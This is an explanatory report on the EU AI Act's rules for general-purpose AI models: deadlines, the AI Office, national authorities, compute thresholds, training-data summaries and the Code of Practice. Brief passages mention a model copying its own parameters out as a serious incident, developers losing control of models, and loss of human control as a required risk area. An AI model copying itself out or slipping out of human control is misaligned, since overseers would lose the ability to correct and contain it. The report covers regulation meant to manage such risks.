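# The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models: the start on 2 August 2025 and the first enforcement

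## What began to apply on 2 August 2025, and who was put in charge?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules get stricter as the risk rises. It bans a few practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and border control. It also requires companies to disclose that chatbots and deepfakes are AI, and leaves most other software alone. A separate chapter covers the large models that many AI products now run on, and its duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

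The Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately, and who supervises whom mostly depends on this distinction. A model is the trained component, such as GPT-5, while a system is the finished product that takes an input and returns an output, such as ChatGPT. A general-purpose AI model can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Some of these models count as posing "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough to threaten, for example, public security or democratic processes. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can also designate models as posing such risk.

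The provider is the company or person, based anywhere in the world, that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of business, even as a free download.

### The timetable

As adopted in 2024, Article 113 of the Act set 2 August 2026 as the general start date, with some parts applying earlier and one later. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, then delayed the rules for high-risk systems and added some new dates.

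| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans on certain practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Model duties, governance, most penalty rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including transparency rules and the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
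| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use (the original date was 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

Springlex, in *Article 113 Entry into force and application*, reproduces the original wording, which has five items for 2 August 2025:

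- Chapter V, the duties of providers of general-purpose AI models.
- Chapter VII, on governance, which covers the EU-level bodies and the national authorities.
- Chapter XII, on penalties, except Article 101, the article that lets the Commission fine model providers.
- Chapter III, Section 4, on notifying authorities and notified bodies.
- Article 78, which obliges authorities to keep confidential the trade secrets, source code and other information they obtain.

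Chapter III, Section 4 began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the rules for high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of that chapter did not. Section 4 governs how a state picks and monitors the testing bodies that will later certify some high-risk systems. The current text at ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, confirms that the Omnibus did not change the list of provisions that apply from that date.

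Chapter IX, on market surveillance, is not on the list, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applied to it. It contains the Commission's powers to investigate model providers and the public's right to complain about a system. Model providers therefore had binding duties for a year before the Commission could punish a breach.

In an open letter of 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause both the model duties and the high-risk rules for two years. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period. About four months later, however, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. According to White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission published this proposal, the Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, and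 the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started. The amendments delayed the rules by sixteen months for high-risk uses and twelve months for regulated products, but did not delay the model duties.

In the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The member states should have set up those authorities by 2 August 2025.

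### The AI Office and the line between models and systems

The Commission created the AI Office before the Act became law, through its *Décision de la Commission du 24 janvier 2024* (2024). In a press release that spring, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* (2024), it promised the Office a key role in implementing the Act, "especially in relation to general-purpose AI models". The Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, so in practice "the AI Office supervises" and "the Commission supervises" mean the same thing.

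The Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose AI models, so no national regulator can open a case against a model provider under Chapter V. Under the original scheme for AI systems, authorities in the 27 member states would do nearly all of the supervising, with the Commission coordinating. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, oversees AI systems that the EU institutions use.

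The AI Omnibus left models where they were and moved a good part of the systems. The 2024 text already let the AI Office supervise a system whose provider had also made the underlying model. The new Article 75 makes that competence exclusive and widens it. The Office alone now supervises:

- systems that run on a general-purpose AI model where the same provider, or another company in the same group, developed both;
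- systems that constitute, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

The rule on same-provider systems does not cover AI in regulated products, AI for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or certain systems that police, border agencies and financial institutions provide. National authorities remain responsible for these.

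The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the model and the product. If a Lithuanian start-up built a recruitment tool on the same OpenAI model, Lithuania's Communications Regulatory Authority would supervise the tool. An employer that only uses ChatGPT also stays under its national authority, because the Office supervises a system's users (which the Act calls deployers) only when they belong to the provider's own group.

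In March 2026, while the Omnibus was still a proposal, Marcelin reported researchers' view that enforcement of the Act remained mostly decentralised. That was a fair description then. It is probably still true of most companies, but it looks doubtful for most of the people affected, because the most popular chatbots come from the companies that train the models.

The Omnibus also gave the Office powers for this new work on systems. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy data and seal records. The Office can accept binding commitments from a company and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of non-compliance. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these companies can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

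### Three advisory bodies, two of them late

Chapter VII also provides for three bodies that advise and have no power to decide cases.

The AI Board, which has one representative per member state, coordinates the national authorities and advises the Commission. The Commission hosted the Board's first official meeting on 10 September 2024, before Chapter VII applied (*Artificial Intelligence Board kicks off work on uptake of AI*, 2024). The European Commission lists ten meetings up to 18 November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the tenth meeting the Board endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for a two-year term.

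The Scientific Panel is the body most closely connected to models. Its 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and evaluate models. National authorities can also ask for their help. The European Commission appointed the experts for renewable 24-month terms, with no more than three nationals from any country, and the experts nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether models can still be monitored, and AI that improves itself.

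The Advisory Forum has 174 members from industry, civil society and academia, whom the European Commission chose from more than 700 applicants. It also has five permanent members: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and three standards organisations.

The Commission appointed both the Panel and the Forum only on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), ten months after the governance chapter began to apply and two months before enforcement. The Forum first met on 19 June, according to the Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2026), and elected its co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November. The civil-society group ECNL points out in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* that the selection ended nine months after the call for applicants had closed, so the Commission lacked structured outside advice while it prepared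 guidelines in the first half of 2026. The Panel's absence arguably mattered more for models, because the AI Office had no standing group of independent experts to warn it formally about a dangerous model during the first ten months that the model duties applied.

### What each member state owed

By 2 August 2025, every member state had to designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. It also had to name one market surveillance authority as its single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other member states, and set national rules on penalties.

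A notifying authority approves and monitors independent testing bodies. Once approved, these "notified bodies" check high-risk systems that need outside certification before they reach the market. A market surveillance authority oversees products already on the market. It can demand a company's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines.

The penalty rules have to fit under three ceilings in Article 99. For companies above the small and medium size, the higher figure in each pair is the limit:

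- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice;
- €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties, including those on high-risk systems and transparency;
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. A group with a turnover of €1 billion risks up to €70 million for a prohibited practice, while a firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small and medium category, but only for the two lower tiers of fines. The AI Office also uses the Article 99 scale when it fines providers of the systems it supervises. Fines for model providers come under Article 101.

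These ceilings covered few violations at first, because the high-risk and transparency duties did not yet apply in August 2025. A state could mainly punish prohibited practices, and only if it had an authority and a penalty law in place.

Most countries did not have both. In May 2025, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that in at least half of the member states it was unclear which regulator would be given the role. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, Marcelin counted eight single points of contact out of 27 on the Commission's list. That list, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, marks three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision. The other five are Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Cyprus and Ireland.

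The list covers only contact points, though, and it lags behind national law. Finland's entry was blank, even though its legislation took effect on 1 January 2026 and names a contact point. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, provides a better count because it tracks both kinds of authority country by country. On 17 June 2026 it found that nine states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had neither. Three of the nine (Finland, Italy and Slovenia) acted under laws that took effect after the deadline, so by the institute's figures at least 21 of the 27 states missed it in whole or in part.

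Member states' preparations varied. Ireland spread the work over about 15 existing regulators, and Euronews (2025) reported in September 2025 that its government considered the country one of the few that were fully ready. Austria had an AI service desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, an advisory board of experts, and separate forums for ministries and stakeholders, but in June 2026 it still had neither of the authorities that the Act requires.

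The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a state for this. In May 2024 it sent formal notices to ten states for failures over their authorities under the Data Governance Act, an earlier law on data sharing, and it later issued reasoned opinions, the last step before court. Eight of those ten also lacked a full set of AI authorities in June 2026, which suggests a habit of late implementation more than a special difficulty with AI.

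### What happens where the authority is missing

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, even if a national parliament has passed no law. But without that law, there is nobody to investigate, impose fines, take complaints or answer companies' questions about what the rules mean.

Denmark shows why the counts need some caution. The Future of Life Institute includes it among its nine finished states because of a law that took effect on 2 August 2025 and named three market surveillance authorities. But when the transparency rules started a year later, the responsible ministry said it was still choosing supervisors, as B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill to settle the matter had lapsed with the March election. Presumably the 2025 law covers only the parts of the Act that applied at the time. Johan Busse, who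 chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, objected that a citizen who comes across an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The business federation Dansk Industri also objected, saying that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary session and want an authority that can guide them.

The AI Office fills only some of this gap. It can act on complaints about a chatbot from a company that also makes the underlying model. But whoever uses an AI system to make a deepfake must label it, and national authorities are normally responsible for supervising those users.

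The lack of a notifying authority causes problems more slowly. The state cannot approve new testing bodies under the Act, so providers who need outside certification have fewer places to go. The Omnibus eases this for regulated products by letting bodies already approved under product-safety law assess the AI in those products, if they meet certain conditions and apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Model providers need none of these national bodies, and from 2 August 2025 they answered only to the Commission.

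## What must model providers do, and which models got more time?

Articles 53 and 54 of the Act apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, and Articles 52 and 55 add duties for providers of systemic-risk models. A company's duties therefore depend on how its model is classified, which is based mostly on the amount of computation used to train it.

### What every provider owes

The text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, consolidated after the AI Omnibus, shows no amendments. A provider must:

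- keep up-to-date technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the AI Office or a national authority on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

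Providers don't have to publish the first two sets of documents, so the summary is the main document outsiders can check. The copyright policy mainly concerns opt-outs. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has reserved that right, for instance through a website's machine-readable settings. Providers must detect and respect these reservations.

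Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. A foreign developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company still builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

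### What systemic-risk models add

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power well before they train a large model, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The notification can be due months before the model is finished. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

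Article 55 adds four continuing duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

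Serious incidents include harms such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission also counts serious security breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) and a model copying its own parameters out.

### The two compute thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality", which is hard to measure. The Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025 set a simpler test, under which a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

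The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP because its task is too narrow, and a model below the threshold is covered if it is broadly capable. When the guidelines came out, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

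The second threshold, 10^25 FLOP, comes from the Act itself and triggers the presumption of systemic risk. For many large language models, a provider can estimate compute with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model processes. The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63 times the lower threshold and 63% of the upper one, so the model is covered but not presumed to pose systemic risk. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, the result is 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the upper threshold, so the presumption applies.

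| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Model A" in the guidelines | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | Not general-purpose |
| "Model C" in the guidelines | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | General-purpose |
| First example above | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose |
| Second example above | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk |

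Model C has less than a sixth of Model A's parameters but was trained on about eleven times as much data, so it crosses the lower threshold and Model A does not. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the upper threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. It overstates the compute of models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Providers can instead multiply the number of chips by running time, peak speed and average utilisation. The European Commission accepts an error margin of 30% for either method.

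The upper threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes later fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. Safety testing and failed experiments do not count. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used another 4 × 10^24 FLOP on work that counts, the total would be 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies. It would usually argue that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished. It cannot argue that its safeguards remove the risk, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the work that Article 55 requires. The extra duties continue while the Commission decides.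 If the Commission agrees with the provider, the duties end on the day it communicates the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

Compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Training methods improve, so the same compute produces more capable models each year. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, makes the problem worse because the European Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore gain much of the larger model's ability while staying far below the 10^25 threshold.

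The threshold also catches too many models. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the threshold reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models would pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Models that only just pass 10^25 today are probably well behind the most advanced ones, so they may not meet the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

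The Commission admits in its guidelines that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It uses compute because it is a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily, often before training, but it is looking for alternatives and may change its approach. The Act also lets the Commission adjust the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The model's provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

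This answer seems good enough for the lower threshold, where a mistake mostly means unnecessary or missing paperwork. It is weaker for the upper one, because rebuttal and designation can correct errors only one model at a time, and designation depends on the Commission or the Panel noticing a dangerous small model.

### Companies that modify someone else's model

The European Commission regards a company that fine-tunes another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens.

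If the company can neither find nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. Oddly, a company that modifies the 70-billion-parameter model without knowing its size or training data would reach the cutoff with a sixty-third of the compute it would need if it knew them.

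The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and training summary need only cover the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties.

The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach one third of the original model's compute, its threshold for treating the company that modifies a model as a provider. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on open models' capabilities with far less compute than that. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a company as a provider, but a company that relied on the one-third figure would have no reason to expect this.

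### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's parameters does not reveal what data it was trained on.

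"Open" has a strict meaning here. The provider must publish the parameters (including the weights), the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission rules out licences that:

- restrict the model to research or non-commercial use;
- require a separate licence above a certain number of users;
- require payment for commercial use.

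A provider can sell optional support and include proportionate safety restrictions without losing the exemption. The exemption no longer applies if the model is available only on the provider's own website and users must pay or see advertisements there.

The exemption also doesn't apply to systemic-risk models, even open ones. The current example is Meta's Muse Wonder, released in October 2026. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that developers could access it through Meta's API, and that whether its weights were open or closed would determine Meta's obligations under the Act. Three days later, *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta had published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open, and kept Muse Wonder closed. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance,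 according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

Muse Wonder is a closed model, so it does not qualify for the EU's open-source exemption. Open weights would probably not have reduced Meta's duties. Meta says the model matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, which comes close to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. If the claim is right, the full set of duties would apply whether the model was open or closed. The exemption matters more for Muse Spark Open, provided its licence meets the conditions and the model does not pose systemic risk.

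### Models released before 2 August 2025

Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. The AI Omnibus did not change this date. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, and *EU AI Act News* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, both still list the same deadline after the amendments.

The provider of a model released on 1 August 2025 therefore has two years and a day to comply. The provider of an identical model released on 3 August 2025 had to comply from the day of release, and has faced possible fines since 2 August 2026.

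The European Commission softened the rules somewhat for newer models by inviting providers who expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It also promised particular consideration for companies releasing their first systemic-risk model. But it did not extend the notification deadline, so a company that was already training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, for release after that date, had two weeks to report it.

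Some developers of older models no longer have full records of their training data. The Commission does not require them to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" material if they cannot do so for past actions, if information about the data is missing, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Developers must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary.

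Whether an updated version counts as the old model depends on how the guidelines define a model's lifecycle. The lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model acquires its general abilities, and includes anything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says that later development by the original provider is "never a new model" and that the one-third test applies only to other companies.

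If a company released a model in June 2025 and a much-improved version in 2026, the improved version also has until August 2027, as long as both came from the same pre-training run. A new run produces a new model, and its duties apply immediately. This rule favours companies that keep improving an old base model, and outsiders often cannot tell from a version number whether a new run took place. But compute accumulates across versions, so an old model can still pass 10^25 floating-point operations through further training.

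### How many training summaries exist, and are they any good?

The AI Office published the template for summarising training content on 24 July 2025, nine days before providers' duty to publish a summary began. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls it a "common minimal baseline". The template has three parts: general information about the provider and model, a list of data sources, and an account of how the provider handled copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. The sources include public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data.

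*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, from the advocacy group Open Future, objects that the template asks for broad ranges instead of the exact figures the group had wanted for the size and composition of datasets. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported confusion about the scope of a requirement to list the "top 10 percent".

Providers were slow to publish summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five in an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. In March, OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press).

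This seems to have changed as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab, the Trinity College Dublin group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, counted 39 summaries on 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 2 December, the tracker on the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page had 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but for which the lab could find none.

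The quality of the summaries has improved less. Blankvoort and colleagues built a method that uses 242 checks to grade each summary on transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people such as copyright holders can find the summary, understand it and act on it). The lab had graded 64 summaries by December, and 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness.

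| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

The top grades went to small developers, which suggests that cost is not the main obstacle. These are researchers' grades, not legal findings, but some of the faults behind them are easy to check. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Most providers cited Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. Some left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners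 need in order to block them.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that filling in the forms better would fix only part of this, because requiring companies to disclose training data will not produce accountability while the practices, standards and reasoning that shape AI systems stay hidden. That may be true, but a list of domains would still be quite useful to a copyright holder who wants to know whether a company crawled a particular website.

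The count of 46 missing summaries is also uncertain, partly because of the lifecycle rule. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI Accountability Lab accepts that one summary might cover both if Luna is the base for Sol, but plans to treat such cases as separate models because both are so capable. The list of missing summaries also includes Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off, as an upgrade to a model from that May. If both came from the same pre-training run, Anthropic has until August 2027 to publish a summary under the guidelines. The count could also be too low, because the list is preliminary and leaves out some models that may well need a summary, including Muse Wonder.

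## Who signed the Code of Practice, and what does signing change?

Articles 53 and 55 state a provider's duties in general terms. For example, a company with a systemic-risk model must assess and mitigate its risks, but the Act does not explain how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of that detail. Signing is voluntary, and providers that sign and follow the Code can use it as evidence that they comply with the Act.

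### Three drafts and a missed deadline

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model developers, academics, rightsholders and civil-society groups, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) by Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs partly for their independence, including having no financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups and published three drafts. Participants could comment on the second draft until 15 January 2025 and on the third until 30 March.

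Article 56 of the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code. The Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August. If the Code had not been ready by then, or if the AI Office had found it inadequate, the Commission could have issued common rules instead. Companies that disliked the drafts therefore couldn't rely on delay to avoid detailed rules.

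On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as the civil-society project CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board also confirmed that the Code was adequate.

### What signatories commit to

The Code contains twelve commitments, under which the European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures (EPRS, 2025). One commitment covers transparency, one covers copyright, and ten cover safety and security.

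For transparency, signatories fill in a standard form that documents the model. According to the law firm Kennedys in *Transparency, copyright, security*, they must also respond within 14 days to questions from companies that build on the model, and consider whether to publish some of the information.

The copyright chapter has five measures. Signatories must adopt a copyright policy, copy only content they can lawfully access, and respect opt-outs when they crawl the web. They must also take steps to stop the model from reproducing protected works, and give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

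The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models, although others may sign it for models of their choice. A signatory works through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess risks, how much risk it will accept and who is responsible, and gives this to the AI Office.
2. It identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
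3. It analyses each risk, partly through simulations and adversarial testing.
4. It compares the results with the limits in its framework and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. It adopts safety measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and security measures against the theft of the model's parameters.
6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release, with the results and its reasons for accepting the risk.
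7. After release it monitors the model, updates the report and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first report runs from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The company sets its own limits and judges its own model against them. The AI Office can read the reasoning, but it does not approve models before release.

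One commitment covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a signatory must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A company could, for instance, have a board committee oversee the risk, make the head of the model team the risk owner, assign monitoring to a risk officer, and ask auditors to check the arrangement. The people in these roles also need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

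### The signatories

The Commission named 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, Euronews reported. The full list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller developers such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Pleias. The list later grew slightly and then shrank:

| Date of list | Names | Arrived | Left |
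|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | | |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | none | none |

These counts leave out xAI, which signed only one chapter. Re-inventa may be Re-AuditIA under a new name, but the European Commission does not say so.

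The eight names were off the list by 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and the Commission's page gives no reason. Signatories can withdraw at any time, so the eight may have left by choice, or the AI Office may have removed them. None is a well-known model developer. The Code is also open to "potential future" providers, so some of them may never have had a model that the Act covers. The shorter list is probably a better guide to who makes general-purpose models, and it still includes all the large companies that signed in 2025.

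Elon Musk's company xAI signed the safety and security chapter and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. It said at the time that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules overreached. A company that opts out of a chapter loses its benefits, so xAI has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, as its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025. He wrote that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* reports that he also cited the open letter in which European companies had asked for a two-year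 pause, and argued that the overreach would throttle the development and deployment of AI models in Europe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign.

According to TechInformed, EU sources responded that companies could choose whether to sign, but that those that didn't would have to demonstrate compliance in another way.

The big Chinese developers have not signed either. In February 2026, the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) listed them and Meta as the notable absences. The European Commission's list of 9 September 2026 still did not include Meta, Alibaba, Baidu or DeepSeek, and xAI had signed only one of the Code's three chapters.

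Meta has signed a different code, on labelling AI-generated content, which the European Commission opened to companies before the labelling duties began in August 2026. It therefore seems to object to the general-purpose AI Code in particular, not to voluntary codes in general. Meta has also acted on the Act's duties for models, for example by publishing a training summary for Muse Spark. Signing the Code makes little difference to that duty, because the training summary has its own template outside the Code.

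### What signing changes in law

A provider has the same duties whether or not it signs, because they come from the Act. Signing affects how the provider proves that it meets them.

The AI Act reserves the "presumption of conformity" for providers that follow a harmonised standard, though some law firms write that signatories of the Code enjoy it too. In EU product law, the presumption means that authorities must assume a product complies unless they can show otherwise. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Until one is published, providers of systemic-risk models may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance", but following the standard itself "grants providers the presumption of conformity" (myctrl.tools, *Article 55.2*). Article 53(4) sets the same rule for the duties of all providers, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital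 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission* repeats the distinction. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) also describes the Code as a tool for the period in which outside bodies develop the standards.

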